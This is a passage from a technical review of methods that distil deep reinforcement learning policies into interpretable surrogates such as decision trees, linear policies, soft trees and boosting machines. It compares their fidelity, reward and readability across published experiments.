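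On three simple control tasks with six tree sizes each, a version of Dpic earned the highest reward in 15 of 18 cases. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because the comparison included four versions of Dpic and only three other methods. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty based on the reward it produced.

The Pong results are more useful for explanation. Li and colleagues used the DQN from the VIPER experiment and limited the trees to a size of 80. They measured how much the states each tree reached differed from those the DQN reached, where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.3445 for VIPER and 0.0871 for Dpic, although the two earned similar rewards. When VIPER trained only on the DQN's games, it stayed about as close to the DQN's states as Dpic did, but its reward fell to −7.6.

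Training on states the tree itself reached therefore greatly improved the play of VIPER's tree, but the tree ended up in different situations from the DQN. Some of its splits may deal with situations the DQN never meets, so the tree can play well and still give a misleading picture of how the DQN normally plays.

The objective can also change which features appear important. Li and colleagues trained trees to copy a network that plays a commercial fighting game. The tree trained by behaviour cloning relied mainly on basic quantities such as distance and the energy available for special moves, while the Dpic tree relied more on which stage of a combination attack the player had reached. The average reward was 188 for the cloned tree, 191 for the Dpic tree and 194 for the network. The researchers find the Dpic tree's explanation more reasonable, but the similar rewards don't show which tree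 better represents the network's decisions.

### MAVIPER: trees for several agents

When several agents act at once, how much harm a mistake does depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents two extensions of VIPER for this case. The oracles were networks trained with MADDPG, a multi-agent method, not DQNs.

The simpler extension, IVIPER, trains a separate tree for each agent, assuming that all the other agents still act like their original networks. This works well if a tree replaces only one network, but less well if trees replace the whole team, because each tree was trained to cooperate with the original networks rather than with other trees.

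MAVIPER trains the agents' trees together. It weights each state by how much value an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the other agents' possible actions. It grows all the trees one level at a time and predicts what each partner's finished tree will do. If too few of the trees are likely to choose correctly in a state, it drops that state from the data, since one agent's correct action may be useless when its partners choose wrongly.

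In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets so that an attacker could not tell which was the real one. With MAVIPER, each defender's tree relied mostly on the position of a different target. With IVIPER, both relied mostly on the position of the real one, which could reveal it to the attacker. Against a range of opponents, the MAVIPER defenders' success rate was 0.77, compared with 0.33 for the IVIPER defenders. The trees were at most six levels deep. Removing either the new weight or the predictions made the defenders worse.

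Milani and colleagues built on VIPER instead of MoËT, a later method that combines several trees, each trained on a different part of the state space. Saulières reports that MoËT copies a network more faithfully and earns more reward than VIPER. Milani and colleagues judged the difference in performance too small to justify a policy that is harder to read.

MAVIPER's advantage over IVIPER did not extend to traffic lights. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) trained trees to control intersections in simulations of two German roads, and MAVIPER produced the longest queues on both. Their method, HYDRAVIPER, averages the Q-values of the whole team and uses the same weighted states to train every tree. In a navigation task, it performed as well as MAVIPER and trained in about 206 seconds, compared with MAVIPER's 21,189. On the Ingolstadt road, the average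 queue length was 19.8 with HYDRAVIPER's trees and 23.0 with the networks they learned from.

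## Linear policies and soft trees as surrogates

VIPER's tree for Pong needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, which is too many for a person to understand. A surrogate can be much smaller if each step weighs several features together instead of testing one at a time. The simplest such surrogate is a single linear formula for the whole policy. A soft decision tree has branches, with a linear formula at every node.

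### One linear formula for the whole policy

A linear policy scores each action with a weighted sum of the state's features, then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, train such a policy with the EXPLAIN algorithm. EXPLAIN records a few of the oracle's games and the Q-values of every action in each state. After that it no longer needs the oracle, whereas VIPER needs it in every round to label new states.

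The Q-values give each action's advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). A DQN always takes its best action, so that action has an advantage of 0 and no other action has a higher one. EXPLAIN adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to increase

Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) − η Σₐ (π(a|s) − π_E(a|s))²

averaged over the recorded states. Here π stands for the surrogate's action probabilities and π_E for the oracle's. The first sum measures how much reward the surrogate gives up, the second measures how far it departs from the oracle, and η sets the balance.

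Suppose the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 0, so the advantages are 0, −0.1 and −10. A surrogate that chooses evenly between the first two actions has an expected advantage of −0.05 and a squared distance of 0.5 from the oracle. One that takes the first action 90 per cent of the time and the third 10 per cent has an expected advantage of −1 but a squared distance of only 0.02. Plain imitation favours the second surrogate, although it loses twenty times as much reward.

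Dispoto and colleagues derive the objective from a lower bound on the surrogate's reward:

reward of surrogate − reward of oracle ≥ Ā − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

Ā is the surrogate's expected advantage over the states the oracle visits, and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, D² is multiplied by 495,000. If the two policies firmly choose different actions in even one state, D is at least 1, and the bound allows a loss of 495,000 points. But the formula assumes rewards of at most 1 per step, so no return can exceed 100. The bound explains why the objective has two parts, but experiments are needed to show that the objective works.

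The first experiment used a DQN that balances a pole on a cart by choosing among 100 actions. The actions are values of x spaced evenly from 0 to 4π, and each applies a force of 3 sin(x). As a result, many actions push the cart almost equally hard. A linear policy trained by imitation alone scored close to the DQN. Adding the advantages raised the average score and reduced variation between runs, probably because the surrogate no longer had to match arbitrary choices between equivalent actions. In a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, imitation alone was enough.

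Even a linear policy takes some care to interpret. The one for Mountain Car has 100 weights, one for position and one for velocity for each of 50 actions. Dispoto and colleagues link the high position weights of the first few actions to pushing left to build up speed. But as with Q-values, only the differences between actions matter, so a single action's weight can't be interpreted by itself.

The third oracle, which traded a financial asset, was a set of boosted trees instead of a neural network and learned only to predict the next price change. Most of its input features had high importance scores. The linear surrogate relied mainly on two of them, and amounted to buying when the volume of the best buy offers exceeded that of the best sell offers and selling otherwise. In a simulation without transaction costs, this rule earned a satisfactory profit compared with the oracle. Dispoto and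 colleagues see the rule as a pattern that the importance scores did not reveal. They may be right, but they compare the two policies' profits and not how often the policies made the same trade, so the rule could also be a different strategy that happens to be profitable.

### What a single linear rule cannot express

With two actions, a linear policy splits the state space with one straight line and takes one action on each side. Suppose d is 1 if the ball is to the right of the paddle and −1 if it is to the left, and u is 1 if the ball is falling and −1 if it is rising. The paddle should move towards a falling ball but away from a rising one, because a rising ball will bounce off the nearer wall and come down on the other side of the paddle.

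| | Ball on the left (d = −1) | Ball on the right (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (u = 1) | left | right |
| Rising (u = −1) | right | left |

A linear policy moves right when w₁d + w₂u + b is positive. For the two states where right is correct, the sums are w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b. Both must be positive, and they add up to 2b, so b must be positive. For the two states where left is correct, both sums must be negative, and they also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of w₁, w₂ and b satisfies both conditions. A tree with three tests gets all four states right because it can test the ball's side separately for falling and rising balls.

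Adding the product d × u as a third feature would also solve the problem, but someone has to know that this product matters. Dispoto and colleagues name the limited range of linear models as a key weakness of their method. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) divides the states into Voronoi cells, each consisting of the states closer to one central point than to any other, and fits a separate linear policy in each cell. A follow-up, *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), also uses action values to draw the regions. An LMUT gets around the same limit by splitting on one feature at a time and using a linear formula in each leaf.

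### How a soft decision tree works

An ordinary tree cannot learn by gradient descent, because a small change in a threshold usually changes nothing. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replace each yes-or-no test with a probability. A node has a filter w, which is a list with one weight for each input, and a bias b. It sends a state x down its first branch with probability

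p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and down the other branch with probability 1 − p. A larger β makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the actions, and the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way.

Consider a tree with one node, weights of 1 and 2, a bias of 0 and β = 1. If the two features are 1 and 0.5, the node gives the first branch a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88. If the leaf on that branch gives moving right a probability of 0.9 and the other leaf gives it 0.2, averaging the leaves gives 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.82, while using only the likeliest leaf gives 0.9. In a tree of depth 8, the average depends on all 255 filters, while the likeliest leaf depends directly on only the 8 along its path. Frosst and Hinton therefore used the likeliest leaf, although this slightly reduced accuracy.

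Training adjusts all the filters and leaves at once to reduce

L = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ Σₐ Tₐ log Q_ℓ(a)

where P_ℓ is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, Q_ℓ(a) is the leaf's probability for action a, and T is the target taken from the oracle. (The paper's formula takes a further logarithm of the sum, but the sum is negative, so that logarithm would not exist.) The gradient almost disappears once a node sends nearly everything down one branch, since the slope of p is proportional to p(1 − p). To keep nodes from getting stuck, Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for unequal use of the two branches and halved its strength at each level down.

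They tested the method on classifying images of handwritten digits. A tree of depth 8 was right 94.45 per cent of the time when trained on the original labels and 96.76 per cent when also trained on a neural network's predictions. The network reached 99.21 per cent, so the better tree made about four times as many mistakes.

### Hard and soft trees for a Cart Pole DQN

In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) fitted hard and soft decision trees to a DQN with 38,531 parameters. The network scored the maximum of 200 in each of 100 test games of Cart Pole. The researchers recorded its actions over 750 games and kept equal numbers of left and right pushes, for a total of 148,452 examples. They then trained both kinds of tree at every depth from 2 to 9.

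They measured fidelity in two ways. For the value error, they started the DQN and the tree from the same 625 states, let each play on, and compared the total rewards V that followed:

error = √(mean of (V_DQN − V_tree)²) / max |V_tree|

To compute the agreement score, they combined ten values of each of the four features into 10,000 states and counted how often the tree and the DQN chose the same action.

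| | Hard trees | Soft trees |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Generally falls up to depth 8 | Generally falls up to depth 8 |
| Agreement with the DQN | About the same at every depth | Highest at depth 9 |
| Depths that match the DQN's reward | All except 3 | 2 to 5, and 7 |
| Parameters in the smallest tree to average 200 | 6 | 52 |

The smallest successful hard tree has just three tests, each with a feature and a threshold. It matches the reward of a network with more than 6,000 times as many parameters, but Cart Pole is an easy game, and Bastani and colleagues needed only one test for a perfect score. Reward is therefore weak evidence here of whether a tree has captured the DQN's policy. The soft trees' extra weights did not improve play.

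The fidelity measures are also limited by the choice of test states. Games start with every feature within 0.05 of zero, while the test states place the cart up to 2.4 units from the centre. The researchers suggest that the measures don't track reward closely because many test states may rarely occur. The grid also leaves out common states, because it limits the cart's velocity to 0.05 in either direction, while a single push in the standard version of the game changes the velocity by about 0.2.

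In Mountain Car, the soft trees agreed with a DQN most often at depth 5, and the researchers suspect that deeper ones overfitted. The depth-5 tree came close to the DQN's reward with 190 parameters to the network's 1,419, but soft trees deeper than 7 had more parameters than the network. In a racing game played from 96 × 96-pixel images, the soft trees could not complete the task. Hard trees of depth 16 or more matched the DQN on each of three single tracks. However, the car always started at the same point, and the validation frames came from the same few laps as the training frames, so the trees may have memorised the laps.

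### Is a filter easier to read than a neuron?

A node in a soft tree computes σ(w·x + b), the same function as a sigmoid neuron in the first layer of a network. Frosst and Hinton argue that the node is easier to interpret because its filter applies directly to the input and its output is used only to choose between two branches. A neuron's effect is harder to isolate because it depends on all the other neurons in its layer, and later layers build on their combined output. Near the bottom of their digit tree, one node only has to separate threes from eights, and its filter responds to the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8.

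Reading a soft tree's filters works for digits because a person can view each filter as an image. A filter over four named features is also easy to read, as a short list of weights. In Dahlin and colleagues' depth-3 tree, the first node gives its largest weight to the pole's angle. For the racing game, a filter would have 9,216 weights, one for each pixel, and no single weight would mean much.

A filter can also simplify the whole tree. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, argue that one test on several features can replace many tests on single features. A soft tree needs only one node to follow the rule "go right if d + 2v is positive", while an ordinary tree has to approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase of separate tests on d and v. However, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*,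 consider soft trees hard to interpret because each test mixes several features. Which kind of tree is easier to interpret probably depends on whether the combined features mean something to the reader. A sum of distance and speed may predict where a ball will land, but a sum of an hour and a temperature has no obvious meaning.

The path to the most likely leaf can also be a poor summary of the tree. If the path has five nodes and each assigns probability 0.8 to the branch taken, the chance of reaching that leaf is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the tree averages its leaves, the other leaves then carry about two-thirds of the weight in its output.

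Ding and colleagues also found that trees trained to imitate the same agent could differ markedly from run to run, both in their structure and in which features ranked as important. A reader who saw only one tree might mistake an accident of training for a property of the agent.

### Turning a soft tree into a hard one

Many researchers therefore train a soft tree and then convert it into a hard tree. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) keep only the feature with the largest weight in each node, divide the threshold by that weight, and let each leaf output a single action.

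Suppose a soft node usually takes its first branch when 3 × angle + 2 × velocity is above 0.6. Conversion drops the velocity and leaves the test "angle above 0.2". If the angle is 0.1 and the velocity 0.5, the original sum is 1.3, so the soft node favours the first branch, but the hard node takes the second. The choice of feature depends on units, as LMUT's influence scores do. Measuring the velocity in units twice as large would double its weight to 4, and the hard tree would test velocity instead.

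The drop in score after conversion varies greatly. Silva and colleagues trained soft trees directly on four tasks, without an oracle, so any drop comes from the conversion. In Cart Pole, the average score fell only from 500 to 499.5, but in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land gently, it fell from 97.9 to −88. Marton and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own trees. They also trained a neural network and fitted hard trees of depth 8 to its actions.

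| Game | Network | Soft tree | Converted soft tree | Hard tree fitted to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −205 | −75 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −124 | −221 | −150 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −854 |

In Cart Pole, Marton and colleagues' trees lost three-quarters of their reward when converted. The two teams' results may differ because Silva and colleagues reported their best agents from a search over many tree sizes, while Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs. The hard trees fitted to the network did better than the converted trees in all four games, but they were much larger, averaging about 292 nodes across the tasks compared with 16.5 for the converted trees.

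*SkillTree* (2024) avoids the largest-weight rule because that rule often clearly harms performance. Instead, it uses the soft tree to act and fits a small CART tree to the soft tree's choices. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) makes the branching hard but keeps all the weights in each node. This conversion changes little if training has pushed the branching probabilities close to 0 or 1, but the reader still has to interpret the filters.

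The order in which a soft tree's nodes are trained also matters. When they all train together, a small change near the top can send states to lower nodes that have not learned to handle them. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) instead trained one node at a time, froze it, and then expanded the leaf whose action probabilities differed most from those of the DQN they were copying. That DQN sets a heat pump to one of five levels based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. They used the largest-weight rule to convert the nodes. Over 14 test days, the asymmetric trees, given enough nodes, earned rewards closer to the DQN's than full trees with the same number of nodes did.

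### Copying a wind-farm controller

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, also tried soft trees and found that using only the most likely leaf ruined the fit. They trained their oracle, a controller for a Belgian offshore wind farm, with soft actor-critic rather than a DQN. Soft actor-critic can output any number as its action.

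The farm sells its forecast output in advance. For every 15-minute period, it then pays or earns an imbalance price on the difference between what it sold and what it produced. When the grid has too much power, the farm can help by producing less, which also reduces its costs. But the final price is known only after the period ends, and a farm of this size can change it. Each minute, the controller sets how far to depart from the schedule, using five inputs: the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated deviation, its estimated forecast error and the minute of the period.

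Plain distillation would minimise the squared difference between the oracle's action and the surrogate's, and would count every minute equally. Some minutes matter far more for the farm's costs, so Bruninx and colleagues gave each example a weight ω:

L = mean of ω(g) (a − â)²

Here a is the oracle's action, â is the surrogate's and g measures how well the period turned out. Because any controller loses money in some periods, g is based on the extra profit over a simple controller that reacts when the price crosses a threshold, rather than on the profit itself. Extreme values are capped, the results are scaled to between −1 and 1, and an exponential makes every weight positive. VIPER's weights reflect how much a mistake could reduce the return, whereas these reflect how well the oracle's action worked out. An example can therefore get a high weight even if a slightly different action would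 have done just as well.

The surrogate is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate curves and pairwise terms:

action = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Each curve fᵢ shows the effect of one input z, and each pairwise term can be drawn as a heat map. A pairwise term could represent the bouncing-ball rule that a linear policy cannot. Many shallow trees make up each curve, but a person needs to read only the finished curve. The full version has five curves and ten heat maps. The researchers also built a smaller version with one curve and six heat maps, keeping the effects an expert could justify.

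They trained on 18 months of data and tested on the next six. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the oracle's actions that the surrogate reproduces, and the cost is in euros per megawatt of capacity per period.

| Controller | R² | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Price threshold | – | 1.47 |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Full boosting machine | 0.61 | 0.36 |
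| Expert version | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Expert version with value weights | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Oracle | – | 0.21 |

A soft tree of depth 3 had an R² of 0.56 when it averaged its leaves but only 0.27 when it used the most likely leaf, which is worse than the ordinary tree. Averaging matters more here than in Cart Pole because the action is continuous, and a tree with eight leaves can output only eight different values when it uses one leaf at a time.

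The expert version with value weights cut costs by 82 per cent compared with no control, while the oracle cut them by 93 per cent. The weights lowered the cost by about 8 per cent without changing R², so they seem to have moved the errors to less expensive moments. This gain is modest and comes from one test period. The farm never ran the controller, but the simulation used real measurements and the grid operator's own price formula.

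The surrogate is less complete as an account of the oracle, since even the full version leaves 39 per cent of the variation in the oracle's actions unexplained. Its price curve has one surprising feature, a sharp cut in output when the price is between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, with weaker cuts on either side. The researchers found the same dip in the oracle's own policy, so at least this feature is not an artefact of the surrogate.

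The expert's changes work against fidelity. In the full version, a positive accumulated deviation raised the farm's output whether or not the farm was already curtailing it. The researchers considered this undesirable and replaced the curve with a heat map that responds to the deviation only when the farm is curtailing. This makes the surrogate easier to defend to the grid operator, but if the oracle responds to the deviation as the full version did, the edited version hides a flaw an explanation of the oracle ought to reveal.

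## Tree size, readability and learning a tree directly

A surrogate is useful as an explanation only if a person can understand it. Small trees are easy to read but often copy the network poorly, while a tree that copies it closely can have thousands of branches. Some researchers prune large trees after training, and others use a language model to describe part of the tree. A third group learns a small tree directly, without a network.

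### One path and the whole tree

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) shows how large an accurate tree can get. The paper's networks, which are not DQNs, control five simulated drones that message each other while searching a grid for three targets. For each drone, CART grew a tree from 100,000 recorded decisions and 50 possible features, such as the distance to the nearest target. At a depth of 10, the trees agree with the networks in 91.2 per cent of new cases. At a depth of 15, agreement rises to 97.9 per cent, and each tree has about 1,800 tests. Increasing the depth to 20 raises agreement only to 98.3 per cent but more than doubles the number of tests, to about 4,200.

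Farooq and Iqbal do not report how much of the networks' reward the trees keep. The nearest measure is how often the drones capture all three targets within 200 steps, which is 43.8 per cent for a model built from the trees and 48.2 per cent for the networks. That would be about 91 per cent of the networks' success rate, but the figures conflict with the same model passing a test that required at least a 70 per cent chance of capturing three targets within 200 steps.

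As with the docking agent's surrogate, a person follows at most 15 tests to explain one decision. This maximum grows slowly with the size of the tree, since one more level can double the number of leaves. But 15 tests are less than 1 per cent of the tree, and they explain the decision only for states with the same result on every test. To find out whether a drone ever moves towards a close neighbour, someone would have to check every leaf that a state with a close neighbour could reach.

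Farooq and Iqbal built their trees mainly for automatic checking, which a computer can do easily. For human auditors, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. These subtrees can show how collisions happen but leave out the rest of the policy.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) marks this difference by calling a model simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once, and decomposable if its parts make sense separately. The drone trees are clearly not simulatable, and some of their tests may not make sense separately either. A test can depend on which of 128 message codes a neighbour sent, but the networks developed these codes during training, so a person would first have to work out what each one means.

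Researchers have not agreed on how large a readable tree can be. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, recall that chess experts struggled to understand an early chess program explained by a complex decision tree. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, call the exact limit debatable and allow at most eight leaves in their trees.

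### Pruning a large tree

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them in three ways. Max-depth pruning removes everything below a chosen level and replaces each lost branch with its most common action. Max-impurity pruning looks at how mixed the actions at a node are, measured as

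1 − Σₖ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the node's examples with action k. If 95 per cent of them are "left" and 5 per cent "right", the impurity is 0.095 and the node may become a leaf that always goes left. An even mixture has an impurity of 0.5, so the node is more likely to keep its branches.

The third method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), counts how often the tree uses each node in play and removes the least-used ones. After pruning with any of the three methods, the program also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which shrinks the tree without changing any decision.

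Removing rarely used nodes is risky because some of them may handle critical states. DACP therefore plays test games after each cut and reverses the cut if the reward falls below

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Here R_prev is the reward before the cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute minimum, and Γ is the original tree's reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earned 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160, so Γ is 190. If the latest tree earned 185, the next tree must earn at least 175. If the latest tree earned 230 in a lucky set of games, the next tree needs to earn only 190. When a batch of cuts fails, the program splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

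DACP did best on most tasks. The table shows some of its steps for Lunar Lander with continuous controls.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

Pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 removed 97 per cent of its leaves and reduced its reward by about 13 per cent. The standard deviation of the reward was between 91 and 158 for the trees in the table, so some of the differences in reward between tree sizes are probably due to chance. Choosing the pruning step with the best result after seeing the rewards would make pruning seem safer than it is.

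In Cart Pole, DACP's last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the reward. The study's only DQN scored −101 in Mountain Car, and its unpruned tree scored −102. That tree never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when the researchers allowed more. But for a simulated walking robot, the tree's reward was only 46 per cent of the network's before any pruning.

DACP protects the tree's reward but does not check whether the tree still agrees with the network. In Acrobot, pruning sometimes raised the reward above that of the original tree, but a tree that plays better can copy the network less accurately, as happened with Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' Cart Pole trees. Pruning could also remove a branch that handles a situation arising once in a thousand games. The test reward might not change, even though an auditor might be especially interested in that branch. Ringer and Tokic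 did no user study, and they note that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one.

### What people could do with a small tree

Silva and colleagues tested their policies on people in an online questionnaire that gave each of 15 participants three policies for Cart Pole: a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. A rule list is a tree in which one branch of every test leads straight to an action, so it reads as "if this, go left; otherwise, if that, go right". To make the network simple enough to work through by hand, the researchers removed its activation functions and reduced each weight to one of two values.

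Participants worked out which action each policy would take in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They rated both the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it.

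The researchers analysed ratings and times, but not how many answers were correct. Participants also had to follow only one path at a time, in small trees with four input features. The results therefore support using small trees to look up decisions, but they do not show that participants understood the whole policy or could have used a tree with 1,800 tests. Silva and colleagues had also trained the tree directly, as a soft tree that they then converted, so it was not an explanation of the network.

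### Giving a path to a language model

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to train a decision tree to copy the agent, then use a language model to explain one path at a time. For each decision, they write out the tests on the tree's path in words and give them to the language model with a description of the game and some examples. The model then writes a short explanation of what the agent is doing.

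In a search-and-rescue game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east, and every test on the decision-tree path to that action checks whether a room is unexplored. A language model can infer from this path that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now.

The researchers tested the explanations on agents with hand-written strategies, so they knew what each agent was trying to do. To assess accuracy, they had GPT-4o rank explanations of 100 situations, and those based on paths usually came first. Because one language model's opinion of another's writing is weak evidence, a human expert also checked 20 explanations for each type of situation.

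The most revealing situations were those in which exploring first and rescuing first would lead to the same move. When the agent was exploring in these situations, path-based explanations named the right strategy 90 per cent of the time, while explanations based on recorded states and actions, or on the current situation alone, never did. Without the path, the model's default answer was that the agent would rescue first. Path-based explanations also contained far fewer hallucinations, or made-up details. But a path covers only the current move. When a rescue-first agent was about to reach its goal, the model predicted the following move correctly only 40 per cent of the time from the path, compared with 75 per cent from recorded states and actions.

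In the third check, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. They did about as well with path-based explanations as with those written by a human expert. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with a path-based explanation as with none, about 14 times as high as with one based on recorded states and actions, and about 18 times as high as with a plain wording of the path. A person who can follow a path may therefore still not see what the agent is trying to do.

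The participants' ratings were a poor measure of how helpful the explanations were. Participants rated explanations based on recorded states about as highly as path-based ones, although they predicted far better with the path-based ones. They also could not reliably spot hallucinations. This is a reason for caution about the ratings in Silva and colleagues' study too, although the faster times in that study support them.

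Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent how an agent makes its decisions. The problem is harder with a DQN because nobody has written down its strategy. If an explanation is wrong, the tree may have copied the network badly or the language model may have misread the tree.

### Growing a tree only where it improves play

Topin and colleagues object to fitting a tree to a network after training, because the tree can become large by copying the network's needless details and still play much worse than the network. Several methods therefore learn the tree directly from the game.

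Roth and colleagues' Conservative Q-Improvement starts with a single leaf that stores a Q-value for each action and updates it with the usual Bellman target. The leaf also keeps trial Q-values for both sides of many possible splits. The estimated benefit of a split is

gain = V × (v_L ΔQ_L + v_R ΔQ_R)

where V measures how often play reaches the leaf, v_L and v_R are the shares of those visits that would go to each side, and ΔQ is the resulting rise in the Q-value on that side. Suppose V is 0.2, and a split would send 60 per cent of visits left with a rise of 3 and 40 per cent right with a rise of 1. The gain is 0.2 × (1.8 + 0.4) = 0.44. The leaf splits only if the gain exceeds a threshold. This threshold falls slowly and returns to its starting value after every split.

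In a robot navigation task, an older method that splits a leaf to represent the Q-values more accurately produced trees averaging 194 nodes and a reward of −75.7. Conservative Q-Improvement produced trees of about 20 nodes and a reward of −18.6. When the researchers tuned it for size, it produced trees of 7 nodes (three tests and four leaves) and a reward of −27.2. They report full results only for this task and do not compare the method with distillation.

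### Training a network that is exactly a tree

Topin and colleagues use a neural network to learn the tree, but change the game so that the network can only act as a decision tree would. The agent sees a lower and an upper bound for each feature instead of the state itself. At each step, it can either check whether a feature is above some value, which tightens one of the bounds but carries a small penalty, or make a move in the original game, which resets all the bounds.

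In the paddle game, the agent might start with only the bounds −3 and 3 on d, the ball's position relative to the paddle. It tests whether d is above 0, gets the answer no, and moves left. The agent's choices depend only on the answers so far, so its tests form the internal nodes of a decision tree and its moves form the leaves. After training, a program can follow every possible series of answers and write out the tree, which matches the network exactly.

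During training, a second network that sees the full state supplies the learning targets. The final policy does not use this network, so the tree still matches the policy exactly. The method works with several learning algorithms, including a variant of the DQN. A Q-network can therefore be equivalent to a readable tree, but only if its designers build it that way from the start.

### The best tree of a given size

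Vos and Verwer search for the best possible tree of a fixed size. They assume complete knowledge of the game and let x(s,a) stand for how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. They then maximise

Σ x(s,a) R(s,a)

where R(s,a) is the expected reward, subject to

Σₐ x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a) x(s′,a)

This condition makes the number of visits to a state equal the number of starts there plus arrivals from other states s′. Further constraints set x(s,a) to zero unless the tree chooses a in state s. A general-purpose solver searches for the best tree and can eventually prove that no tree of that size does better. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The method also can't be used on a game whose transition probabilities are unknown.

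The researchers compared these trees with VIPER's on 13 small tasks. Each tree had at most seven tests, and VIPER's teacher had the exact Q-values instead of a DQN's estimates. After two hours, the solver's trees scored higher on eight tasks, tied on three and scored lower on two. The solver proved its tree optimal on seven tasks, and VIPER matched the optimum on only three of these. VIPER therefore does not always find the best tree of a given size, even when its teacher has exact Q-values.

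In Frozen Lake, the player must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the largest version, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the solver's tree scored 0.68, where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible policy. The teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the moves there. But a player following that small tree never reached the right-hand side, and too few leaves were left to avoid the holes on the left. The solver's tree used its leaves for the route its player took.

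In eight of the 13 tasks, a tree with seven tests was enough to come close to the best possible policy. In one navigation task, a tool needed 68 tests to copy the best policy exactly, but a tree with seven tests performed equally well. A surrogate's size can therefore reflect the complexity of the policy it copies more than the difficulty of the task.

### Improving the whole tree repeatedly

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that doesn't need complete knowledge of the game. Decision Tree Policy Optimization starts with one leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round it does the following:

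1. The tree plays for 10,000 steps, and the program estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected.
2. The program raises the target probabilities of the better actions and lowers those of the worse ones.
3. A standard regression method fits an entirely new tree to these targets, and the program keeps it if it improves the training objective.

Suppose the tree gives moving left and moving right a probability of 0.5 each, and moving left works better when the ball is to the left. The new targets in those states might be 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and the next tree would probably split on the ball's position. The method builds a new tree every round, so it can replace a poor split near the top, which Conservative Q-Improvement cannot do. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most likely action.

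The method adjusts action probabilities instead of learning Q-values. Silva and colleagues give a reason for doing this with soft trees. In their analysis of a four-state task where the correct threshold was 2.5, updating the action probabilities had a single stopping point, at about 2.465, while Q-learning had five, only one of which was correct.

### Comparison with distillation

The table compares directly learned trees with trees that VIPER fitted to a teacher. A higher score is better in every row.

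| Task | Limit on the tree | VIPER | Direct method | Direct method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 16 leaves | 367.1 | Policy optimisation | 493.8 |
| Acrobot | 16 leaves | −87.2 | Policy optimisation | −85.4 |
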